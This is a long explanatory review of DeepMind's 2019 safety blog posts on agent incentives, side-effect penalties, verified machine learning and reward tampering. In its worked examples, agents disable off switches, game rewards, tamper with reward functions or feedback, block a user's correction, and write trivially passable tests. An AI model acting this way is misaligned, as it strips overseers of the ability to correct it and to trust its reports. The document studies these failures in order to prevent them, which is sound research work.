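# The DeepMind Safety Research blog in 2019: agent incentives, reward tampering and verified machine learning

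## The blog, its 2019 posts and its intended readers

The DeepMind Safety Research blog is a Medium site where safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence company, explain their technical work to outside readers. It opened on 27 September 2018. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced it the same day on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had discussed the risks of advanced AI for years. Vika is Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who co-wrote one of the 2019 posts. DeepMind was already well known for AlphaGo, the program that beat top players of the board game Go, and its declared aim was a general artificial intelligence that could help with any problem.

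Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini wrote the opening post with the DeepMind safety team. They divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, and said that later posts would broadly fit this scheme. They expected their views to change, but thought the three areas were broad enough to provide "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research".

At least four posts followed in 2019. Tom Everitt wrote "Understanding Agent Incentives with Causal Influence Diagrams", about diagrams of cause and effect that show what an AI system could gain by observing or changing something. Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, with Alexander Turner of Oregon State University, wrote "Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects", about penalties that discourage a system from disturbing its surroundings more than its task requires. Both were out by 3 June 2019,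 when Wiblin and Harris (2019) listed them in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*. Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal wrote "Towards Robust and Verified AI", about testing, training and proving that a neural network behaves as its designers require. DeepMind published an article by the same four people on its main website on 28 March. Everitt, Kumar and Marcus Hutter wrote "Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering", which proposed preventing tampering by having a system judge its plans by its current goal, whatever goal it might have later. A LessWrong member linked to the post on 14 August.

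### Specification, robustness and assurance

In the 2018 framework, a specification is a statement of what a system is for. DeepMind's researchers distinguished three versions, which MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* explains for a general reader. The ideal specification is what the makers want, the design specification is the objective they write down and optimize, and the revealed specification is the one that the system's behaviour fits. A specification problem is a mismatch between the ideal and revealed specifications. In a later post, DeepMind researchers gave the example of a student who copies someone else's homework. The teacher wanted the student to learn the material but could only reward correct answers, which copying produces.

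Robustness is a system's capacity to keep working within safe limits when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or through deliberate interference. The standard example is an image classifier fooled by small changes to its input. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, too little for a person to notice, the network labels the picture a race car with the same confidence.

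Assurance concerns people's ability to understand and control a system while it is running. An off switch gives people control only if the system does not interfere with it. In one of the small simulated worlds discussed in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, an off switch can end the run before the agent reaches its goal, but the agent can disable the switch.

These boundaries are not sharp. The sloth is a robustness failure under the 2018 scheme, but Kohli and colleagues treat it as a violation of a specification, the requirement that an invisible change to a picture should not affect its label. They use "specification" for any relation that must hold between a network's inputs and its outputs. Such a relation is narrower than Ortega and Maini's statement of purpose and much easier to check by computer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, nonetheless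 uses the same three headings to sort AI safety problems in one of its briefs.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

Three of the four 2019 posts concern reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training a system by scoring what it does. The system, which researchers call an agent, acts in steps. At each step it receives some information about the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment changes. A rule called the reward function, usually a short program, turns the new state into a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's way of choosing actions so as to raise the total reward over time, which researchers commonly write as

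r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, one of the two values that Krakovna and her co-authors tried, a reward a hundred steps further off counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. With γ at 1, the other value, every reward counts in full.

The designer's intentions affect this sum only through the reward function. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel and loses a little for each second it takes. If a vase stands on the quickest route, knocking it over doesn't reduce the robot's reward, because no term in the reward function covers vases. The designer would have objected if asked, but nobody writes down every object that a robot should not break.

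In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call the task of building agents that act as their users intend the agent alignment problem. They trace its difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. Instead of writing reward functions by hand, they propose letting the system learn one from its interactions with the user, an approach Jan Leike also described on the blog. This helps with the vase if the user's reactions teach the system that broken vases are bad. But an agent that can influence the learning process may be able to influence what it will count as success. This is one form of reward tampering, in which the agent gains reward by changing the process that produces it. In reward gaming, also called specification gaming, the agent exploits that process without changing it, as the student who copies homework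 exploits the marking scheme.

### Bugs and gridworlds

Kohli and colleagues wrote for people who build software. Their article appeared on DeepMind's main site in a series on the theories behind the company's research. It focuses on bugs, which they define as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. They write that programmers have spent decades learning to find bugs, with tools ranging from small automatic tests to mathematical proof. Machine learning developers have mostly relied on a cruder check, training a system on one set of data and measuring its average performance on another, which can miss rare but serious failures. The older tools are also hard to apply to neural networks, which may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers and have little of the structure that lets engineers reason about ordinary programs piece by piece.

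The word "bug" presents the research as a continuation of good engineering, which gives readers with no interest in superintelligent machines a reason to keep reading. But the term applies only if somebody has stated correct behaviour in advance. Kohli and colleagues know this, and their examples are requirements that one can at least hope to write down: stability under small changes to the input, safety constraints, and predictions that obey the laws of physics. The article ends with four directions for future work, the last of which is systems that learn a specification from partial human guidance.

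The incentive posts instead take their evidence from diagrams and from gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated agent moves from square to square. Krakovna and her co-authors used boards such as Sushi, Vase and Box, each built to bring out one kind of bad behaviour. In Box, the agent can push a box into a corner, the side effect that the penalty should prevent. A researcher can work out the best behaviour on such a board and trace a fault to a particular choice in the penalty's design, which would be very hard with a large trained system.

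The researchers used small gridworlds to study much larger problems. Krakovna and her co-authors hoped that side-effect penalties might one day support a formal theory of what happens to the world when an agent optimizes it, and might lead to "a minimalistic form of value alignment". *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, the later journal version of the reward-tampering work by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, opens with the question of whether people can get "arbitrarily capable" RL agents to do their bidding. Gridworlds are a reasonable way to study that question, up to a point. If the best possible behaviour in a gridworld includes interfering with the reward, any agent good enough to find that behaviour has an incentive to interfere. How often the trained systems of 2019 would have found it in a realistic setting is a separate empirical question, and Krakovna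 and her co-authors listed more complex environments among their open questions.

### Press coverage and the 80,000 Hours interview

The blog's launch had drawn some attention from the technology press. Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* highlighted a comparison of AI to a rocket, in which everyone aboard will enjoy the benefits of the trip and engineers have to design safety in from the start.

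The Kohli post received fuller press coverage. The article that MacSurfer carried appeared in the same week as the post, gives its Medium title, and quotes several sentences that also appear in the version on DeepMind's main site. Techzine's *DeepMind wonders what failure means to artificial intelligence* retold the story, citing the technology site ZDNet. Both pieces emphasise that AI researchers do not yet know what failure is and that people have too little say in setting the limits within which a network should work. But Kohli and colleagues had defined failure plainly, and most of their article describes methods for finding it or ruling it out. The reporters had taken the last item on the list of future work, the difficulty of stating correct behaviour precisely, and made it their main theme. This distorted the post, though perhaps usefully, because Kohli later gave the point more weight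 himself.

He did so in a long interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers addressing the world's most pressing problems. Kohli had then been at DeepMind for two years and led both its team for safe and robust AI and its programme for applying AI to science. Wiblin asked whether it would ever be possible to prove that the machine learning systems people want to use perform safely. Kohli thought the technical problem was hard but workable. He saw specification as the greater difficulty, because "you can only verify what you can specify". He said that checking a network against its training examples is trivial, and that checking whether its answer survives small changes to the input is harder but under way. Nobody yet had a good language for expressing richer requirements. A data set does not define a task, and a system can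 do well on a benchmark without solving the problem the benchmark represents.

Kohli also described his group and DeepMind's technical AGI safety team as sister teams that share techniques. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that could in principle solve any problem.) His group looked at failures that happen today, and the other team looked at very hard problems that he expected within a few years. The blog's two groups of posts are divided in roughly the same way. Kohli thought the underlying problems were much alike, with a clear exception in how requirements are stated. A designer can use a narrow vocabulary to state requirements for a system deployed in a narrow domain, but it is not obvious what vocabulary would be enough for a system that can attempt anything.

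Wiblin described to Kohli a common picture of the field, in which some researchers make AI more powerful and others clean up after them. Kohli rejected the idea that safety is a tax on progress and compared it to a seatbelt, which hardly matters on a drive of one kilometre, but on a drive around the planet, those who finish will tend to be those who wore one. The arithmetic supports him, since a driver with a one in 100,000 chance of crashing per kilometre would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one crash over 40,000 kilometres. Wiblin added that nobody building a bridge employs a separate department to stop it from falling down. According to the interview's introduction, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested retiring the term "AI safety research" on similar grounds.

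Both comparisons involve failures that everyone recognizes, since a crashed car or a fallen bridge is a failure to its builder as much as to its user. The incentive posts deal with failures that are harder to recognize, in which the agent does exactly what its reward function rewards and every measure of performance looks good, but the outcome is not what anyone wanted. Wiblin also asked whether there was a case for delaying some work on capabilities until safety research had caught up. Kohli said that it depended on the context. He thought caution was right where a system will make safety-critical decisions, but that experiments meant to find the limits of a technique could go ahead more freely.

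### The argument over novelty

The sharpest response to the incentive work came from people who had thought about AI safety for longer than most machine learning researchers. When the reward-tampering post appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, its companion site for AI safety research, one commenter objected that the accompanying paper spent many pages on the fairly simple idea that an agent that evaluates plans by its present goal has no reason to change that goal. Forum members had been saying this in various forms for at least a decade. The commenter was struck that the authors called their result perhaps surprising while conceding that it brought RL closer to decision theory, the general study of rational choice. Some researchers had taken up decision theory because it describes agents that keep their goals. The authors replied that they had not expected to surprise anyone on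 LessWrong, but that many RL researchers do find the result surprising.

Two other commenters are identified in the replies only as Charlie and Steve. Charlie complained that people in the field kept solving the same problems and worried that this was a sign that the field was unhealthy, though he saw value in working out elegant solutions to well-defined puzzles. Steve recognized the proposal as the answer to what the researcher Abram Demski had called the easy problem of wireheading, but still congratulated the authors on showing how to put the principle into practice. Wireheading is an older and looser word for an agent's seizing control of its own reward.

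Everitt conceded most of the criticism. He agreed that solutions had been around "for quite some time" and told Steve that the paper should have pointed out how closely its categories matched Demski's, though Demski's distinction did not cover one kind of tampering. He defended the paper as useful to its intended readers, researchers who knew RL better than they knew the safety literature. For them, the existing explanations were scattered across many papers in incompatible notations. The paper brought those explanations into one framework and matched each remedy to the type of tampering it prevents. It was motivated by a question he had considered for several years, whether one could "redeem RL from a safety viewpoint" or would need some quite different foundation for safe general AI.

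That defence is more persuasive for a survey than for a discovery, and Everitt seems to have been content to defend the paper as a survey. He replied to Charlie's worry about repetition that summarizing the community's "folklore" would bring new members up to speed more quickly. The strongest evidence anyone in the exchange offered that RL researchers needed the lesson was the authors' own experience of talking to them. Another commenter welcomed the paper because DeepMind's name would help old ideas reach new readers, but complained that its authors were still too attached to reinforcement learning, with its running totals of reward, to represent everything that people care about.

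## What an agent has an incentive to observe, influence or leave alone

Everitt offered RL researchers a common framework, the causal influence diagram (CID), which he had explained in his earlier 2019 post. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) sets out the theory and defines an incentive as the difference between the best result an agent could expect as things are and the best it could expect if it also knew some fact or controlled some part of its surroundings. Everitt and his colleagues wanted to find such differences from a diagram of what affects what, because people can often draw one without knowing the exact probabilities.

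### Causal influence diagrams

A CID is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node stands for a number the agent tries to maximize on average. All other nodes are chance nodes. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent knows when it chooses.

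The paper's running example is a machine learning system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The system's utility is the user's fitness, which depends on calorie intake and on physical activity. The system cannot measure activity. It receives a step count from a fitness tracker, together with a rough estimate of walking distance based on nothing but the step count. The arrows are:

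- physical activity → step count → estimated walking distance
- physical activity → fitness ← calorie intake
- information links from step count and estimated walking distance to calorie intake

A test called d-separation shows which nodes can carry information about which others. It checks every route between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, to see whether the route is open. Where the arrows run straight through a node or fan out from it, knowing that node's value closes the route. Where two arrows meet head to head, the route is closed unless the value of that node, or of something downstream of it, is known. For instance, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off a house alarm. The two are unrelated, but once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two nodes are d-separated if every route between them is closed, and learning one then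 adds nothing to what is known about the other, whatever the probabilities. If any route is open, they are d-connected, and learning one may add something.

### The two criteria and the fitness tracker

An agent has an observation incentive for a node X if it can achieve strictly higher expected utility with an information link from X than without one. A diagram with a single decision is compatible with such an incentive if and only if X is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. This criterion applies only when X is not downstream of the decision, since the agent can't know the result of a choice before making it.

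Physical activity passes this test because an arrow runs directly from it to fitness, with no node between them to close the route. The estimated walking distance fails because both of its routes to fitness are closed. One runs through the step count, which the system already observes, and then through physical activity. The other runs through calorie intake, and is closed because the test takes the decision as given. The step count passes because it has an open route to fitness through physical activity.

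Suppose the user is active on half the days, and 80% of the time the step count correctly shows whether the user is active. A recommendation scores 1 if it suits the user's activity that day and 0 if it doesn't. A system that follows the step count scores 0.8 on average. It would score 1 if it knew the activity itself, so it has an observation incentive for physical activity. It would still score 0.8 without the distance estimate.

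An intervention incentive on X exists if the agent could expect more utility by also choosing how X behaves. To check for one, one first deletes the information links from observations that failed the previous test, here the link from the distance estimate. The diagram allows an intervention incentive on X if and only if a path along the arrows still leads from X to a utility node. Physical activity has such a path because more exercise improves fitness. The step count has one because a more accurate count would allow better recommendations, and the tracker's firmware has one because it affects the step count. The distance estimate has none because its only path ran through the deleted link.

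A system can have one of these incentives without the other. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system could gain by observing them, but dirtying them by other means would not make anyone fitter. Conversely, if the system knows the firmware completely, it gains nothing more from knowing about the engineer who designed the tracker, though a more skilful engineer would have helped it.

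### Fairness and question answering

Everitt and his co-authors applied the observation criterion to a well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a larger share of men than of women because women had applied to more competitive departments. They compared two imaginary universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One wants strong students and the right number in each department, and has no incentive to observe gender. The other also secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and may be using department choice to infer gender. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, so examining that path alone cannot distinguish them. The developers of a machine learning system know what objective they gave it, whereas an outsider may not know a university's real aims.

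The second application is a system that answers questions and earns reward for being right. If asked for a company's share price a week ahead, it could earn its reward through a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a respected forecast of bankruptcy may drive investors away and bankrupt the company. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the world to the reward. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy in 2017, which he called a counterfactual oracle. The operators toss a biased coin after each question. If it lands heads, they read the answer and set the reward to zero, so the world no longer affects the reward. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect the world, and the operators later score it against what happened. The drawback is that nobody can use the answers on which the system is scored.

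### What a diagram can rule out

If the diagram is right, a missing path proves that there is no incentive, but a path that is present does not prove that there is one. If one calorie recommendation were best for active and inactive days alike, the fitness diagram would look the same, but knowing the user's activity would not improve the recommendation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria can overestimate incentives. Christopher Meek had proved that almost every choice of probabilities makes d-connected variables dependent, and they thought his theorem could probably be adapted to show that such cases are rare. This seems too hopeful, because a recommendation that is best by a clear margin on every kind of day stays best when the probabilities shift a little, so the cases without an incentive are not isolated.

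The 2019 paper is inconsistent on this point. The main results in its September revision concern whether a graph is "compatible with" an incentive, meaning that some choice of probabilities would produce one. According to the instructions for applying these results, which omit that qualification, "there is an intervention incentive" if and only if the path exists. A reader who used only the instructions would mistake a possible incentive for an actual one.

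Even a finding that an agent has no incentive to observe or influence something depends on the diagram including every arrow. Players of *Super Mario World* have found sequences of moves that make the game run arbitrary code, an influence that few people drawing a diagram of the game would have included. The theory also assumes a perfectly rational agent. The paper calls this assumption almost always unrealistic but defends it as the limit that more capable systems approach.

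### Later versions of the theory

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, including Everitt, 2020) identifies a further fault in the 2019 definitions, which count things that an agent has no means of achieving. Under those definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about. The paper proposes a control incentive, which an agent has on X only if there is a path from its decision through X to its utility. In the fitness example this leaves only fitness itself, because a calorie recommendation cannot change the user's activity, the step count or the firmware.

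In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues merged this work with the 2019 preprint and replaced both. They returned to the older names "value of information" and "value of control" for observation and intervention incentives. They renamed the control incentive an "instrumental control incentive", and used "response incentive" for changes in the world that every optimal policy reacts to. A diagram now "admits" an incentive, a term that keeps the more careful 2019 meaning. They also proved that, for diagrams with one decision, each of the four graphical tests is as sharp as a test based on the graph alone can be.

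The new concepts changed the treatment of fairness. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school, and race affects which school a student attends. Once the predictor knows the school, race adds nothing, so race has no value of information. But if a different race would have led an applicant to a different school, every optimal prediction would also change, which is unfair by one standard definition. If the predictor could not see the school, race would be worth knowing, but the predictions would no longer respond to it. An observation incentive for a sensitive trait is therefore a poor sign of this kind of unfairness, although the Berkeley example might have suggested otherwise.

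*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a later blog post by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, described a case in which such diagrams predicted how actual learning algorithms behave when people can interrupt the agent. Algorithms that search for the highest-scoring policy account for every effect of interruption, so they have reason to disable an off switch and to hide what they would do. Q-learning, a common RL method, has neither incentive because it updates its estimates as though the agent will always take the best next action. Gridworld experiments matched both predictions.

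By 2025 researchers were applying the diagrams to language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used them to justify a training method in which the agent maximizes only its immediate reward, and an overseer provides the foresight by judging each step. They proved that such an agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary RL agent has one on all of them. In one experiment a language model wrote tests for a program, then the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The new method gave lower measured rewards but better programs. Farquhar and his colleagues warned that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model may pursue schemes that its training never rewarded.

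There is now some direct evidence linking incentives to behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) reports a benchmark in which language-model agents can break a rule to finish a task. The agents rarely broke the rule, but making the shortcut more useful or indispensable increased rule-breaking more than describing the stakes as higher did, roughly as an analysis of incentives would predict.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that a CID treats one agent as acting in an otherwise random world, and that the calculations grow exponentially once several agents reason about one another. They mainly criticise using CIDs to measure whether a system has a goal at all. The objection applies less to the incentive criteria, because these start from an objective that the designers wrote down. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl,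 Ward and colleagues (2026) used CIDs to study whether feedback can train a system to report its beliefs honestly about things its trainers cannot see. They proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to succeed, even if the feedback is never wrong. The training may instead produce a system that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept. The paper, which Everitt co-wrote, goes well beyond the 2019 theorems but keeps the same three kinds of node.

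### Penalties for side effects

An agent has an instrumental control incentive only over things that are useful to it. The delivery robot gains nothing from the broken vase itself, since no arrow leads from the vase to the reward. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2021 that their definition excludes such side effects.

The side-effects post dealt with them by changing the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, whose March 2019 revision the post summarized, gave the agent at each step

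task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The weight matters because some tasks require irreversible changes. An agent that has to make an omelette should break eggs, and a large enough task reward will outweigh the penalty for doing so. The small gain from a quicker route should not outweigh the penalty for a broken vase.

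The designer has to choose a baseline, and the paper compares three. The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it. *Inaction* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. *Stepwise inaction*, which comes from Turner's work, is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. Stepwise inaction needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the comparison has to run both versions of events forward, with the agent idle, until the vase breaks in one of them.

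The designer also has to choose a measure of deviation:

- *Unreachability* is 1 − R(current; baseline), where R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R shrinks with the number of steps needed.
- *Relative reachability* is the average, over all states, of how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline.
- *Attainable utility* replaces states with a set of other reward functions, and averages the change in how much of each the agent could still earn.

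Relative reachability and attainable utility can count only losses, or count gains as well. Suppose an agent could reach eight of a world's ten states from the baseline. One action leaves it able to reach seven of those eight and another leaves three, and neither allows a return to the baseline itself. Undiscounted unreachability is 1 for both actions, while relative reachability is 0.1 for the first, which loses one of the ten states, and 0.5 for the second, which loses five.

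### Results on the four gridworlds

Krakovna and her co-authors trained a simple Q-learning agent with each combination and averaged the results over 20 runs. For every penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best behaviour by the designer's true standard, which the agent never saw. A real designer could not tune β this way, so the successes somewhat overstate how well a penalty would work in practice. The failures are more convincing because none of the eight values worked.

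| Gridworld | Behaviour to avoid | Penalties that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | Rescuing a vase from the belt for a reward, then putting it back to break | Most measures with the inaction baseline |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it is stuck | Unreachability, with every baseline |
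| Survival | Disabling an off switch | Relative reachability and attainable utility when they count only losses, with the inaction baseline |

In Sushi and Vase, an agent with no penalty behaves well most of the time, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 out of 1. These boards test whether adding a penalty makes the agent behave worse. When the person eats the sushi, many states that were reachable at the start become unreachable. A penalty based on the starting state counts this against the agent, so the agent interferes. The unreachability penalty avoids this problem only because the agent can never return to the starting state, whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect what the agent does about the sushi.

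In Vase, the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. Under the inaction baseline, each step with an intact vase therefore counts as a deviation, so the agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then end the penalty by letting the vase break. The undiscounted measures that count only losses avoided this behavior because they don't penalize taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible. The discounted attainable utility measure that counts only losses sometimes avoided it, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning. With stepwise inaction, the agent behaved well under every measure because it is penalized only once for each change.

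The agent's failure in the Box environment comes from the unreachability measure, and no choice of baseline fixes it. The agent has to move the box to reach its goal. Even after the safer push to the right, it cannot restore the exact starting position, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side. Unreachability is therefore as high for that push as for the one into the corner, so the agent takes the shorter route, which pushes the box into the corner.

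The off-switch result is the most awkward. If the agent does nothing in Survival, the switch ends the run and the agent can reach no further states. Disabling the switch keeps more states within reach than doing nothing would, so a penalty that counts only losses of reachable states doesn't apply. When the penalty also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone, but such a penalty also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

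Relative reachability and attainable utility with stepwise inaction did best across the first three boards, but Krakovna's group could not test them on Survival because the group's method of computing delayed effects did not work there. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) had introduced that board and used stepwise inaction on it. The paper's agent that learned without a model of its surroundings failed. The switch ends the run only if the agent hasn't disabled it within two steps, so an agent that waits for one step can still disable it on the next. If the measure is the reward for staying switched on, comparing a single step gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparison with an actual shutdown would give 250 at the paper's discount factor of 0.996. Turner's group proposed looking several steps ahead, which requires a model. In their tests, as few as five randomly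 generated reward functions were enough to protect the box, although none of them described the side effect.

Serious difficulties remain in using these penalties outside a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states and used a simulator to find the baseline. A board of 100 squares with one agent and one box already has 9,900 states and about 98 million ordered pairs, so a practical version would need a small set of representative states. The average also treats all states as equally important, which people do not. Doing nothing can also be a harmful baseline. For an agent driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any point leads to a crash, and a penalty measured against the crash would not discourage the agent from spilling the passenger's coffee. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would have to know the task to define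 it, and the penalty was supposed to work without that knowledge.

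## Reward tampering and the proposal to judge plans by the current reward function

A side-effect penalty is part of the reward function, so it works only while that function stays as the designer wrote it and receives accurate information about the environment. The August 2019 post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter dealt with agents that can tamper with the function or the information it receives, and the accompanying paper gave the argument in detail.

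### Gaming and tampering

In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a trained agent found that it could score more by driving in a small circle, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats, than by finishing the race. Similarly, the best policy for a lift controller that minimizes total waiting time is to pick people up promptly and never let them out, because time inside the lift does not count as waiting. These are cases of reward gaming, in which the scoring program runs as written and on accurate information, but was written to reward the wrong behavior.

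In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward or the numbers that program uses. The clearest real example Everitt and colleagues give is from experiments on rats in the 1950s. Researchers put an electrode into the brain's pleasure centre, and the rats kept pressing the button that stimulated it, even forgetting to eat and sleep. In a hypothetical example, a program that looks after a company's computers finds that one variable in memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It raises that variable far beyond its normal range and starts encrypting the system so that nobody can lower it again.

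RF-input tampering falsifies the information that reaches the program but leaves the program itself unchanged. A cleaning robot would do this if it held a photograph of a tidy room in front of its own camera. The 2019 paper concedes that this can also be classed as reward gaming, since a better program would have checked that the picture was genuine. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different remedies, and a remedy for faked inputs would not help in the lift example.

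The 2019 post and the first three versions of the paper treat feedback tampering as a separate type of reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the human feedback from which it learns its reward function. In one example, a city-management system that learns residents' wishes through a web form discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon approves all its own actions. The 2021 version treats this as a way of tampering with the reward function. It also replaces the term "incentives" with "instrumental goals", uses a different gridworld, and renames "TI-aware" agents "TI-considering" and "TI-unaware" agents "TI-ignoring".

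### The change of objective

Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t, leaving out the reward function, and Θₜ for the reward function in force at that time. The reward is then R(Sₜ; Θₜ). A standard RL agent choosing an action at time k maximizes the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over the times t after k.

It can raise this sum by improving the states or by changing how the program scores them. In a causal influence diagram, the second option appears as a path from the action through Θₜ to the reward. Current-RF optimization changes one subscript:

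Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The agent still predicts future states, but it scores all of them with the reward function it has when it decides. Its action comes too late to affect Θₖ, which removes the path through the reward function and leaves only the path through the state. Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested the idea in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

The agent needs what the paper calls query access, meaning that it can obtain the reward function's score for a state without visiting that state. The ability to plan is not enough, because many planning agents learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received. Such an agent may tamper by accident, record the high reward that follows, and from then on correctly predict that tampering brings high reward. A copy of the current reward function would give a plan to tamper a low score.

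### Rocks and diamonds

The 2019 paper's main example is a board on which an agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. At each step the reward is

Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area.

The reward parameters start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, which is what the user wants. Each parameter has a tile on the board, and stepping on the tile reverses the parameter's sign. One diamond in the goal area earns the agent 1 per step. If the agent reverses the rock parameter and then brings in one diamond and two rocks, it earns 3 per step, so a standard agent tampers. A current-RF agent judges that plan by the original parameters, under which the same goal area is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so it has no reason to prefer it.

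But the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function is in force then, and the designer has to decide whether the agent should plan for that. A TI-considering agent predicts that reversing the rock parameter would make it collect rocks, which its current reward function scores badly, so it walks around the tile. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its current reward function will always guide its actions. If the tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond, this agent walks over it and then starts collecting rocks.

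On this board the TI-considering agent is therefore safer, but the other agent is safer when the reward function starts out wrong. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for each rock and nothing for diamonds, although the user wants diamonds, and the agent has four steps left. As in a smaller worked example in the paper, an attempt to gather a rock always succeeds and an attempt to gather a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time. After the first step the user will correct the reward function to reward only diamonds, unless the agent uses that step to block the correction.

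| Agent | Expected score if it blocks the user | Expected score if it does not | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 | Blocks the user and gathers rocks |
| TI-considering | 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Blocks the user and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | 3 | 4 | Gathers one rock, accepts the correction, then gathers diamonds |

The standard agent blocks the user because rocks are easier to get. If diamonds were easier, it would have accepted the change. The TI-considering agent blocks the user whichever is easier, because diamonds are currently worth nothing to it. Only the TI-ignoring agent ends up gathering diamonds as intended, and it does so because it mistakenly expects to gather four rocks, when it will gather no more rocks after the correction.

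The mistake makes the agent correctable only in a weak sense. It doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't keep correction possible either. In the paper's example, the agent can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The agent may know that the user wants a million diamonds and will then try to change the reward function. It starts the process anyway because its current reward function rewards every diamond, and by the time the user objects, neither the user nor the agent can stop the process.

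Everitt's group suggests that, among common learning methods, Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring, and SARSA, a related method that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering. A designer who wants an agent that accepts correction would have to make sure it doesn't accidentally learn the more accurate view of its own future.

### When the argument fails

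The claim that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal of changing its reward function depends on three assumptions about that function:

- *Private*: nothing in the environment responds to it, except through the agent's own actions.
- *Uninformative*: reading it does not teach the agent anything useful about the environment.
- *State-based*: it scores the state of the world, and gives no points for which reward function is in force.

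An agent's reward function isn't private if others can read its code. Suppose a trader offers goods that the agent's current reward function values at 10, in return for a later payment that it values at 4. The trader hands over the goods only to agents whose reward function makes them pay their debts. An agent that would keep the money gets nothing unless it rewrites its reward function to value paying debts. A TI-considering agent expects to gain 6 from the rewrite, and a TI-ignoring agent expects to gain 10 because it doesn't foresee that it will pay, so both rewrite the function. The 2019 paper acknowledges such cases and points to the study of games between programs that can read one another's code, where an agent may need to change its own reward function to get a good contract.

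The other two assumptions can fail in more ordinary ways. If a user revises the reward function after finding out where the diamonds are, the revision contains information the agent could use, so the agent may benefit from causing the revision.

### Learning what the user wants

If the agent learns its reward function from people, a TI-considering design is a poor choice. In one variant of the gridworld, an expert who gives correct feedback and a fool who is happy with anything both chase the agent. The TI-considering agent runs from both, because any feedback would change its present goal. Once the expert has caught it, it runs only from the fool, but if the fool catches it first, it runs from the expert. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't run from either person or look for the expert, so it learns the right goal only if correct feedback is more likely to reach it than incorrect feedback.

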